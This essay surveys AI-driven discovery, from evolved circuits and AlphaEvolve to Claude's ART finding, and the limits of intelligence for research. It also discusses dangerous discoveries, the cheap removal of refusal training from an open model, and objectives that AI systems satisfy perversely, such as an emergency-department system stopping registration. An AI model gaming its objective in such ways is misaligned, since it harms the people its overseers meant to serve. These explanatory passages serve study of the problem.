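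Thompson began with fifty random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring of the higher scorers filled the other 49 places. No circuit in the first generation could distinguish the tones. The top scorer gave a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 220 the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 it separated the tones except for some rapid glitches, and the last faults disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

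Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed to perform well. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and a few of these had no wired path to the output. He suggested that these few influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The chip's designers had meant its logic gates to act as on-off switches, but the evolved circuit used whatever the transistors did, including behaviour that digital designers take care to avoid.

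According to Thompson, a person designing such a circuit on paper would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other. These restrictions make a design understandable but exclude circuits like this one. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human design would need significantly more silicon, though he admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

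The circuit also had weaknesses that a conventional design would probably have avoided. It worked perfectly over the experiment's ten-degree temperature range, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another hundred generations there restored perfect performance.

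### A language model proposes and a program scores

Thompson's mutations were random, so nearly all were useless or harmful. A language model can suggest changes with some chance of helping. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name built on this idea. The user supplies a program to improve and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from a database, shows them to a language model with their scores, and asks for specific edits. It then runs and scores the edited program and adds promising results to the database, so a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it.

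AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found its method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such algorithms. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this took 15 successive changes.

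Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every level. Matrices with about a million rows have ten levels, so they need 19 percent fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method.

Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years "in this setting". The qualification is needed because earlier methods used fewer multiplications under narrower conditions. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47, but Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* notes that it works only in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 in 1970, but it assumes that *ab* equals *ba*. This is false when *a* and *b* are matrices, so the method cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4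 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) also mentions an earlier announcement of a result similar to AlphaEvolve's. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve beat the best known method in 14 of the 54 matrix sizes DeepMind tried and matched it in 38, so it fell short in the other two.

People have since improved the algorithm. Dumas and colleagues used a symmetry of matrix multiplication to turn it into an equivalent one that uses fractions instead of complex numbers. A direct translation of their formulas takes 1,216 additions and other minor operations besides the 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 204 of these minor operations. In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications for ordinary arithmetic,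 but thought it unlikely to be the minimum.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to a more theoretical question. The work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the proven upper limit on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60 percent of this gain came from reformulating the problem and applying standard machine learning methods, before they used AlphaEvolve. If the exact value of ω claimed in November 2026 holds up, it will replace this limit.

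### Designs that physicists had to decode

The matrix algorithm is a list of formulas, so anyone can check that it works by multiplying them out. In experimental physics, a computer can likewise calculate that a design works, even if people are unsure why.

In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna published a program called Melvin, which designs experiments with entangled photons. It placed simulated components such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters in random arrangements, calculated the quantum state each would produce, and kept the arrangements that produced a state the physicists wanted. It could then reuse a successful arrangement as a single component in later designs. Melvin found a way to entangle three photons in more than two dimensions after the group had been unable to design one. Dharna and colleagues write that people first dismissed some of Krenn's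 computer-designed experiments as impossible and that later work validated them.

One unexpected arrangement overlapped the light from two crystals so that nobody could tell, even in principle, which crystal a pair of photons had come from. Krenn's group recognised the effect from an experiment that Leonard Mandel's laboratory published in 1991, and worked out how to use it to produce many kinds of entanglement. In 2017 they showed that such experiments can be drawn as graphs, with each photon path as a point and each crystal as a line between two points. If every detector registers a photon at once, the crystals that produced the photons form a set of lines that touches each point exactly once. Physicists can now use graph theorems to tell which states these experiments can produce.

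Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari applied a similar approach to gravitational-wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025). These instruments send laser light down long arms and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. The search varied the layout and settings of a simulated detector within realistic equipment limits. For some astronomical sources, the best designs would let a detector see up to 3.7 times as far, and so observe up to fifty times the volume of space. The researchers explained the physics behind some of the designs and published fifty for others to study.

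*Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that one of the computer's layouts sent light around an additional three-kilometre ring. Adhikari's team linked this to a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried, so the explanation was partly in print already, as with Melvin's crystals. These designs are good evidence that physicists had overlooked options, but much weaker evidence of ideas beyond human understanding.

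### Why people miss them

People miss most options because there are so many, but they also miss good ones close to what they already know. One cause is the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 by filling the largest jug and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several similar puzzles, Luchins gave people jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. Most of them used the practised method, which still works. People who had not done the earlier puzzles usually saw that 23 − 3 is enough.

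Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in chess experts in 2008. They showed them a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the shortest win. Experts who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, the experts found the shorter one. In related experiments, when a familiar solution was present, experts performed like players about three standard deviations weaker. The best players were the least affected, so expertise also offers some protection.

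In these experiments, individuals working for a few minutes missed solutions well within their ability. A whole field, with many people working for many years, should miss fewer, unless its members share the same habits, as poker players did. Noam Brown, who led the development of the poker program Libratus, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that people normally bet between a quarter of the money in the pot and one and a half times that amount. Libratus sometimes bet a hundred times the pot. Top players had long ignored very large bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason. But these bets turned out to be extremely effective when made with the right hands and the right balance of bluffs.

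Some options that seem overlooked are ones people have considered and declined. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, played against Meta's program Diplodocus, which often opened as Germany by building a navy instead of an army. He suspects that experienced players could raise their average results by copying it, but he avoids the full opening because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Diplodocus was trained to maximise its average result, whereas Zijlstra also cares about consistency, so an option that is best for the program's objective can be a poor choice for his.

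Machines can pick up human habits too. Language models learn from human text, and AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games. The network rated Move 37 as a very unlikely choice for a human player, but AlphaGo could still play it because it had a way to test moves that people would not make.

### What happens without a good scorer

All the searches described in this section had an automatic way to score a candidate, which many problems lack. The rules of Go determine who won, algebra shows whether a matrix method is correct, and Thompson measured a voltage.

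The most obvious requirement is that tests be fast. Thompson's 250,000 tests took about five seconds each. At one day each, running them on a single chip would have taken 685 years, and in fields such as medicine one test can take far longer than a day. Better proposals reduce the number of tests needed, so each test can take longer. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, needed millions of suggestions from a language model, so each test had to take no more than about twenty minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. It also saves time by giving weak candidates only a few easy tests. But Novikov and colleagues still exclude problems that require experiments by hand.

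The score must also reward partial progress. In Thompson's earlier attempts, the score depended only on whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, and the search failed. Slightly better early circuits scored no higher than the others, so the search could not build on them.

Finally, the score must be faithful, meaning that candidates that score well also do well at the real task. Thompson noticed that small measurement errors gave points to useless circuits that just connected the input to the output. The search would have become stuck on these circuits, so he adjusted the formula until they scored zero. He could do this because he had found the flaw, but a search cannot distinguish a good solution from one that benefits from a scoring error, since both raise U, the stated objective.

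People can score candidates themselves when no automatic test exists, but they are slow, and their scores reintroduce the habits the search was meant to escape. Go players first took Move 37 for a mistake. If AlphaGo had learned from experts' ratings of its moves instead of from the results of games, it would probably have learned to avoid that move. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to rate qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. This is faster than human scoring, but the ratings are only as good as the model's judgement.

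GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets is a partial exception. No external program scored the model's attempts, and mathematicians checked the result only afterwards. The model had probably learned which steps tend to succeed by training on problems with checkable answers. So a system can search without an external scorer, but someone still has to check the results.

A simulator can replace slow experiments if it includes everything that matters. Physicists know the equations for lenses, mirrors and laser light very well, so Krenn's simulated designs have a good chance of working in a laboratory. But a search inside an ordinary simulation of digital logic could never have found Thompson's circuit, because the simulation would have treated each gate as a perfect switch and left out any influence between unconnected cells. The search might instead have found designs that worked only because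 of errors in the simulation.

Real experiments include all the physics, but only under the conditions tested. Thompson tested on one part of one chip at roughly one temperature, and the circuit came to depend on all three. He proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, but warned that success was uncertain because nobody could test every combination.

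Engineers often combine the two methods. They simulate many designs, build a few of the best, and use any failures to correct the simulator. This works only when some failures are acceptable, as they are for a circuit on a laboratory bench. It would not have helped with Wiener's war machine, which nobody could test in a real war.

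## The benefits hoped for and what limits them

The hope is that many problems remain unsolved only because the answers lie outside the options people have considered. The search for better superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, was one such problem. Until 1986 physicists looked mostly among metals and alloys, and the best one worked only below about 23 kelvin (−250 °C). Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, tried copper-based ceramics, although ceramics usually conduct badly. One of them beat the record, and within a year other groups had made a related ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Companies now use such ceramics in the magnets of experimental fusion reactors.

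Institutions have overlooked options too. People who want to give a kidney to a spouse often have an incompatible blood type, but two such couples can sometimes swap donors. The surgeon Felix Rapaport suggested this in 1986, and in 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to arrange swaps among large numbers of couples. Swaps, which required no new medical technique, now enable more than a thousand transplants a year in the United States.

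The most ambitious hope is that medicine, energy, materials and government hold a great many solutions people have not yet conceived, and that a system far better than people at searching would find them in years instead of centuries.

### How much more intelligence would help

The best-known statement of this hope is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in October 2024. Its main idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

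Amodei thinks powerful AI would help a great deal with one part of biology, making major discoveries. He estimates that about one such discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and it is often a new way to measure or alter living things. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the projects were cheap or looked unpromising. He concludes that ingenuity is scarcer than money or laboratory time, and guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, eliminating most cancers and perhaps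 doubling the human lifespan.

The evidence does not fully support Amodei's predictions, which he describes as guesses. The usefulness of CRISPR is obvious in hindsight, but in the 1990s it was one of thousands of unexplained features of bacterial DNA, and biologists needed cheap genome sequencing to make sense of it. Researchers who make several major discoveries may be more talented, or they may have better equipment and funding because of their first success.

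It is too early to judge the forecast, because the five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. His definition, repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, requires a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks and direct experiments. The mathematical results of 2026 meet one part of it, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a prediction in June 2025 that is easier to check. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, which fairly describes what happened in mathematics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help to cure all diseases within about a decade. In September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that he expected "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases,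 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

### Results in chemistry and biology

In August 2025 Aarti Krishnan, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported in *Cell* that they had used AI to design antibiotics against two drug-resistant bacteria. For gonorrhoea they started with about 45 million molecular fragments. Neural networks trained on laboratory results predicted which fragments would harm the bacterium. The researchers then discarded fragments that looked toxic to human cells, as well as those that resembled existing antibiotics, to search beyond what chemists had already considered. From one promising fragment, two generative programs built about seven million complete molecules. The researchers chose 80 of these, but chemical suppliers could make only two. One of the two, NG1, killed the bacterium and worked in infected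 mice.

For the other bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*, the programs designed more than 29 million molecules without a starting fragment. The team had 22 of them made, and six worked well in the laboratory. One cleared a skin infection in mice. These are strong results for so few tests, but most drugs that work in mice later fail in people.

AI proposals can also be much further from practical use. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list the next year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

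In a 2026 Anthropic project, researchers asked the company's model Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The usual search software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other oddities, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. An expert reading the sequences may notice one, but nobody can read billions of sequences.

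In *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, Goel (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picking out 3,500 candidate systems and writing reports on the best 20. One copy noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, beside an enzyme gene in a giant virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR has a similar layout in bacterial DNA. Anthropic named the system ART. Goel notes that biologists already knew the enzyme, so the new part was the arrangement around it.

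Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that the cells copy them into short pieces of RNA. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that ART can edit genes, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had already made essentially the same finding. He says he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that the group used the same published data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic later used. The group had not published its findings, but Mestre had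 uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had shared its research with the model.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim that the company took his work deliberately. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. It also quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein as saying that AI is good at finding a needle in a haystack. Finkelstein also noted that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer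 Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing.

If Mestre is right about the dates, a person had already found ART, even if Claude found it independently. The case is better evidence of Claude's speed than of its ability to find solutions nobody had thought of. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the analysis that Claude finished in 21 hours.

CRISPR's history suggests how much time faster discovery could save. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, biologists showed in 2007 that they belonged to an immune system, and in 2012 Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues turned part of that system into a programmable cutting tool. The first regulator approved a CRISPR treatment in 2023. If someone reading the DNA had understood all this in 1987, patients might have been spared the 25-year wait for the tool, but probably not the 11 years of development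 and trials that followed. The whole process would have been about three times as fast.

### Why intelligence may not be the limiting factor

Amodei does not expect intelligence to solve everything at once, and lists five things that may hold progress back however clever the researcher is: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and customs, and the laws of physics. For example, cells take time to divide, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

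In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only two days, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about twenty. Better measurements help even less in the atmosphere, because the smallest errors double fastest. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that detailed weather forecasts have a limit of about two weeks, no matter how good the measurements are.

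People can sometimes control a system that they cannot predict far ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold some chaotic systems in a regular rhythm. This requires measuring the system frequently and having a way to act on it. Engineers can do this with a laser but not with the weather.

Missing data is a different kind of limit. An experiment with a yes-or-no result can be relied on to rule out at most half of a set of equally likely explanations. If existing knowledge leaves 1,000 of them, no researcher can count on finding the right one in fewer than ten such experiments. A better thinker can choose experiments that come close to this minimum, and can start with fewer explanations by learning more from old data. Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, accounted in 1915 for an oddity in Mercury's orbit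 that astronomers had known about since 1859. But more thought can't supply missing data. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.

Even when intelligence makes some steps of a project much faster, the steps it cannot speed up can limit the overall gain. If a fraction *f* of the project's time cannot shrink, speeding up the rest can make the project at most 1/*f* times as fast, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original time is fixed.

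The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They concluded that tasks which are essential but hard to improve may set the rate of growth, however good machines become at everything else. Suppose that output depends equally on two tasks, thinking (*T*) and experimenting (*E*), and that neither can easily replace the other. A standard formula for this case is:

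output = 2 / (1/*T* + 1/*E*)

If thinking (*T*) and experiments both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *T* to 10 gives 1.8, and unlimited thinking gives only 2. If thinking can replace experiments more easily, the ceiling rises or disappears. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is therefore about how far good reasoning can replace experiments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be slow. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, which takes time because people and organisations must change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and workflows around many small motors instead of one central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that some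 knowledge comes only from experimenting on people, which society rightly limits. They doubt that every task leaves much room for improvement, and expect, for example, that no AI will predict political events much better than trained people with good tools.

The argument that slow physical steps will limit AI's benefits is weakest in fields that have no such steps. In mathematics, a model can search for a proof and a computer can check it without waiting for cells to grow or factories to change, and the field moved faster in 2026 than most people expected. That progress is little reason to expect the same speed in medicine, which still depends on slow physical steps.

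Amodei agrees that the other factors will hold intelligence back at first, but expects it to find ways around many of them. Each project may have a minimum length, for instance, but thousands can run at once. AI could also invent quicker experiments or run laboratories. Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. But Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, says robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

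### Whether a better thinker needs fewer experiments

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He imagined a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam. He thought that by the third frame it would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity as a possible explanation, though perhaps not the most likely one. Such a system might cure a disease after a handful of experiments.

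Protein structure prediction is the best evidence for this view. Working out the shape of one protein in the laboratory can take months or years, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold often predicts it accurately in minutes. It can do this because it learned from well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had measured over several decades. A second example is enterololin, an antibiotic candidate that Jon Stokes and colleagues at McMaster University reported in October 2025. An AI program took about 100 seconds to predict which bacterial protein the drug attacks. The prediction replaced most of the experiments, though the group still did some to confirm it, and the work took about six months instead of the usual two years.

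A drug that takes people five years to discover and six years to test in trials takes eleven years in total. If AI discovered it in a week, the total would fall to just over six years, which is less than twice as fast. Discovering it in a second would save only one more week.

But this calculation assumes that the drug works. According to figures from BIO, an American industry association, only about 8 percent of drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 were likely to reach approval. Suppose a laboratory tests one drug at a time and failures take three years on average to show. At that rate it would spend about 40 years on trials before its first success. If better predictions raised the chance of success to one in two, the average would fall to nine years. In practice companies test many drugs at once, so the main gain would be about six times as many new drugs for the same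 money and number of volunteers. Knowing which drugs will work would therefore help medicine more than finding candidates quickly.

A much better drug can also shorten the trial. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Small effects take more patients to detect. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 percent, but only about 17 if it raises the rate to 90 percent.

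Small trials, however, miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Some outcomes also take a fixed time to appear, so a six-month trial cannot show that a drug prevents dementia ten years later.

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best real example. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December. Amodei thinks two months might have been enough. But the speed depended on the disease as well as the vaccine. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, and its main result rested on 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group. Those infections came quickly because the virus was spreading fast. Testing an equally good vaccine against a rare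 disease would have taken years.

Amodei hopes to speed up research on ageing with biomarkers, measurements that change early and predict how a patient will do later. But biomarkers can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. In 1989 a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. The drugs had improved the biomarker, so only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the harm.

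### Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves

Research meant to do good can also lead to dangerous discoveries. Around 2000, Australian scientists modified the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive to control wild mice, and accidentally made a virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Software designed to avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them.

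Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing great harm, no authority can settle the worst conflicts between states, and some people have destructive motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

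Bostrom's main example is an imagined world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain, but physicists did not know this in advance. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds to dismiss the hypothesis, though he does not claim it is true. He also argues that protecting against such a technology might require surveillance of everyone, which has obvious dangers of its own.

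The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) applied this idea to superintelligence in *ASI existential risk*. He uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people, a much higher threshold than Bostrom's. He argues that deep knowledge of nature brings power to do both good and harm, as quantum mechanics helped to produce both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would acquire such knowledge far faster than people, so if a recipe for ruin exists, it might find one soon. Its makers could train it to refuse dangerous requests, but others could remove the training or build systems without it. Some people want mass destruction, and they would then have access to the recipe. He concludes that the danger would remain even if every system did exactly what its user wanted.

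To show that people can remove such training, Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful about pandemic viruses. The example of a destructive group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits, some of them scientists, which attacked people with the nerve agent sarin in the 1990s. The cult killed dozens of people, far fewer than it had hoped.

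Aum's failure also counts against Nielsen, because the cult had knowledge, money and staff and still found the practical work hard. The bottlenecks that delay cures also delay weapons, but not equally. An attacker has no reason to run the trials in thousands of people that a company needs to show its drug is safe and effective.

Nielsen thinks the best objection to his view is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. He doubts that they could still do so if dangerous discoveries came very quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one major discovery in a thousand is a black ball. A hundred discoveries then carry about a 10 percent risk of producing at least one. At one discovery a year, people would have a century to strengthen their institutions before they had taken that risk, but at Amodei's tenfold rate they would have ten years. Faster research could also produce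 better vaccines and detectors in that time, so much depends on whether the defences come first. Scientists sometimes stop before a danger appears. In 2024 a group warned in *Science* that immune defences might not recognise mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules, and called for a halt to work on them. The group included researchers who had worked towards making such bacteria.

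A discovery can also do great harm without an attacker or anyone noticing for decades. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors were looking for a safer refrigerant, because the gases then in use were toxic or flammable, and leaks had killed people. They chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither toxic nor flammable. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades in the air, long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this explanation in 1974, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, but the hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

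The case of CFCs suggests that faster invention can make slow harms worse. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, and greater intelligence would not shorten that delay. If companies had introduced fifty years' worth of new chemicals in five, all of them could have been in wide use before the first ozone measurements showed anything wrong. But Molina and Rowland found the danger mainly by calculation, eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Chemists had studied how chlorine breaks down ozone in the laboratory by the mid-1930s, so a better thinker might have seen the danger forty years earlier if it had asked where the gas went after it leaked.

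## Why a solution can meet the stated goal and still do harm

CFCs met Thomas Midgley's two requirements for a refrigerant because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Nobody had thought to require that a refrigerant also spare the ozone layer. CFCs therefore met the stated objective but damaged the ozone layer, which the intended goal included protecting. A machine searching for chemicals that met the same two requirements would have had no basis for rejecting CFCs either, however well it searched.

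### Perverse instantiation, unforeseen maximum and edge instantiation

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for outcomes that satisfy a goal but defeat its purpose, as in "The Monkey's Paw". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, gives the example of an AI that people ask to make them smile. The AI acts on their facial muscles or brain chemistry without making their lives better.

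An unforeseen maximum is a perverse instantiation that occurs when designers choose U because they believe the best way to raise it is something good, but they haven't considered another way that raises it more. Some perverse instantiations have other causes. For example, if a manager knows about a loophole and leaves it open, the result is not unforeseen.

Edge instantiation is a still narrower problem, an unforeseen maximum that lies at an extreme of the option space. GreaterWrong's *Edge instantiation* proposes that most objectives people might write have their maximum there. But an unforeseen maximum need not be extreme. The designers of a navigation program that looks for the quickest route may not foresee that it will send lorries along an ordinary road past a school.

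Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a semi-formal statement of the problem. Let C be the policies that the designers consider, as before, and let M be the larger set that the AI can consider and carry out. U(π) is the score that policy π would earn on average, and V(π) is how well it would serve the intended goal. An unforeseen maximum exists when three conditions hold:

- π1 has the highest U of all the policies in C.
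- π0, which lies outside C, has the highest U of all the policies in M.
- V(π0) is far below V(π1).

Suppose a hospital's emergency department sees 200 patients a day and each waits three hours. Its managers tell an AI system to reduce the 600 hours of waiting recorded each day. U is the number of recorded hours a policy removes. V is the benefit to patients on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is the current service. The managers consider the first five policies in the table.

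| Policy | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Publish live waiting times | 30 | 5 |
| Take blood tests on arrival | 60 | 15 |
| Add doctors in the evening | 120 | 25 |
| Send minor injuries to a nearby clinic | 150 | 20 |
| Treat simple cases in a separate queue (π1) | 210 | 40 |
| Stop registering patients (π0) | 600 | −90 |

Across the managers' five policies, U looks like an excellent guide to V. The policy with the highest U also has the highest V, and the correlation between them is 0.94. Including the sixth policy changes the correlation to −0.85. The managers could not learn this from their own list, however carefully they studied it.

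The sixth policy has a real precedent. In the 2000s, English hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, because the clock started only when the patients came in.

Surprise alone doesn't indicate harm. Suppose the system had instead found a new way of scheduling scans, with a U of 300 and a V of 70. The managers would have been just as surprised, and the first two conditions would still hold. Only the third condition distinguishes an unforeseen maximum from a discovery. Experts hadn't considered Move 37 or the proof about primitive sets either, but both were welcome because U and V hardly differed. AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win, and the mathematicians wanted a correct proof.

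### Why the highest-scoring option tends to be extreme

The best option by U is often much worse than people hoped, whereas it might be only slightly better or worse if U and V differed only by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why in a 2014 discussion on the website Edge. When an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, he wrote, the system will often set the remaining ones to extreme values.

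A solution can meet the stated goal and still do harm when a variable left out of the goal competes with it for something such as time, money or material. Suppose a self-driving car's only objective is to reach the airport quickly. Each increase in speed gets it there slightly sooner and makes the journey slightly more dangerous. Because the objective ignores danger, the best speed by that measure is the highest that the engine and road allow. The objective gives no reason to make the temperature inside the car extreme, because temperature hardly affects the journey time.

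Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the goals of superintelligent machines, suggested giving them the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. He meant it to produce happiness. According to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The goal counts smiles regardless of size, so the machine would make them as small as possible, because faces a tenth as wide, high and deep yield a thousand times as many from the same material.

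Hibbard's goal is ambiguous because "smile" covers many things, and maximisation makes the problem worse. A system that maximises the number of smiles would always pick the smallest possible smile, whereas a system that picked at random from everything the word covers would rarely do so, though it might well disappoint him too.

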